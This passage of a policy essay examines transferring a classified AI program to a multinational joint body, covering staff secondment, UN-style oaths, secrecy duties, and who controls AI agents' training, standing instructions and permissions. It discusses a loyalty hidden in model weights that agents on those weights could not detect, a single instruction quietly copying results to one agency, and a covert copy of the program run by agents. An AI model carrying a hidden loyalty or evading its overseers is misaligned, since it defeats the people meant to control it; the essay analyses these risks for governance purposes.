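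### Contracts, oaths and old secrets

The joint body would first have to decide who employs the existing staff. If the lead state lent them on secondment, they would keep their pensions and a job to return to, so more of them would probably agree to come. But they would also know that their old employer controlled their next promotion. The United Nations had this problem with Vladimir Yakimetz, a Soviet official on secondment who asked for asylum in the United States in 1983. The UN let his contract lapse at the end of that year, and the International Court of Justice later let the decision stand.

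Direct employment would weaken the home service's hold on staff, but it would also make leaving that service a bigger step. A sensible compromise might be to directly employ the few dozen people who can access the weights or change the model, and take everyone else on secondment.

UN staff promise to act only in the organisation's interests and not to take instructions from any government. Under Article 100 of the UN Charter, member states promise in turn not to try to influence them. An oath gives an honest employee a clear reason to refuse a former boss's requests, though it won't stop a spy.

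The United States has strained such promises before. In 1952 the UN's first Secretary-General, Trygve Lie, dismissed American employees who had refused to answer a Senate subcommittee's questions about communism. In January 1953 President Truman ordered loyalty investigations of all American staff. The UN's tribunal later awarded compensation to eleven of those dismissed. If the same thing happened at a joint body in the United States, its American engineers would learn that the US government could still end their careers.

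Secrecy duties would be the most awkward practical problem. Americans with clearances sign an agreement that binds them for life. In 1980 the Supreme Court let the government take a former CIA officer's earnings from a book he had published without permission, even though the government didn't claim that the book contained secrets. An engineer who told a German colleague about an old failed experiment might be committing a crime, but staying quiet might look like obstruction, because the joint body couldn't easily tell caution from sabotage.

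The handover agreement should therefore release staff in writing from their old duties, topic by topic, and protect them from prosecution for what they do in their official roles, as UN staff are. It would also have to specify what they may not tell the lead state. Otherwise an American official could ask an engineer who used to work under them for the other members' plans, and the engineer would have conflicting duties to two government bodies, one to keep the plans secret and one to answer.

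A right to refuse projects, which DeepMind workers have demanded, might reduce leaks, since a worried employee could move to other work instead of going to a newspaper. The founders would need to keep the right narrow, because someone who wanted the handover to fail could also use it to refuse to train their replacement. A bonus paid only once the replacement could run the system unaided would be harder to abuse.

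### Whose instructions would the AI agents follow?

AI agents, models that carry out long tasks with little supervision, may be harder to transfer than human staff. They already write much of the code at leading companies, and a classified program would presumably use thousands of them. They can't resign for a better salary, but at the handover they would be partway through tasks the lead state had set, using accounts it had created.

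An agent's behaviour depends on several things, and different people can change each of them:

| What shapes the agent's behaviour | Who can usually change it | What the joint body would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Training, including any written principles the developer trains it to follow | A team with the weights and many chips | Approve the principles and retrain the model if they differ |
| Standing instructions, the text an agent receives before each task | Engineers with access to the configuration | Approve the text and record its fingerprint |
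| Accounts and permissions | System administrators | Cancel the old ones and issue new ones |
| Saved notes and unfinished tasks | The agents and their supervisors | Review them, or delete them and start again |

Forethought's draft treaty deals with the top row by making the limits on the model's principles a major decision. Those limits should prevent the model from being loyal to any one country or person. The draft doesn't list standing instructions as a major decision, so the United States could presumably set those with its ordinary majority. An instruction to send a copy of every result to an American agency would require one line of text and no retraining. The founders could close this gap by including the standing instructions in the software whose fingerprint they check before releasing their parts of the key. They would then have to approve every change, which could become tedious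 if the program revises its instructions every day.

A contractor might also have its own obligations to the lead state. The legal researcher Charlie Bullock told Nolan that Google's Pentagon contract requires the company to remove technical safeguards that stop the government from doing something lawful. A joint body that hired a company with such a contract would need to make sure the duty didn't extend to the body's own model.

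Changing the agents' instructions wouldn't remove a loyalty that the lead state had hidden in the weights. The joint body also couldn't rely on the agents to check for one, because they would be running on those same weights.

AI agents would make the joint body less dependent on people who might leave, since an agent that has read the program's code and records can explain them to a newcomer. They would also make it easier for the lead state to run a hidden copy of the program. This once would have taken hundreds of researchers, any of whom might have objected or told an inspector. With agents doing most of the work, a few trusted people might be enough, which would make interviews and whistleblowers less useful to the other members.

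The safest way to take over would be to stop every agent, cancel its accounts, and restart the work under instructions the founders had approved, with people from several member states reading the logs. That would interrupt the research for days or weeks. A lead state worried about a rival close behind would probably ask to keep the agents running, and the other founders would have to decide whether to believe its stated reason.
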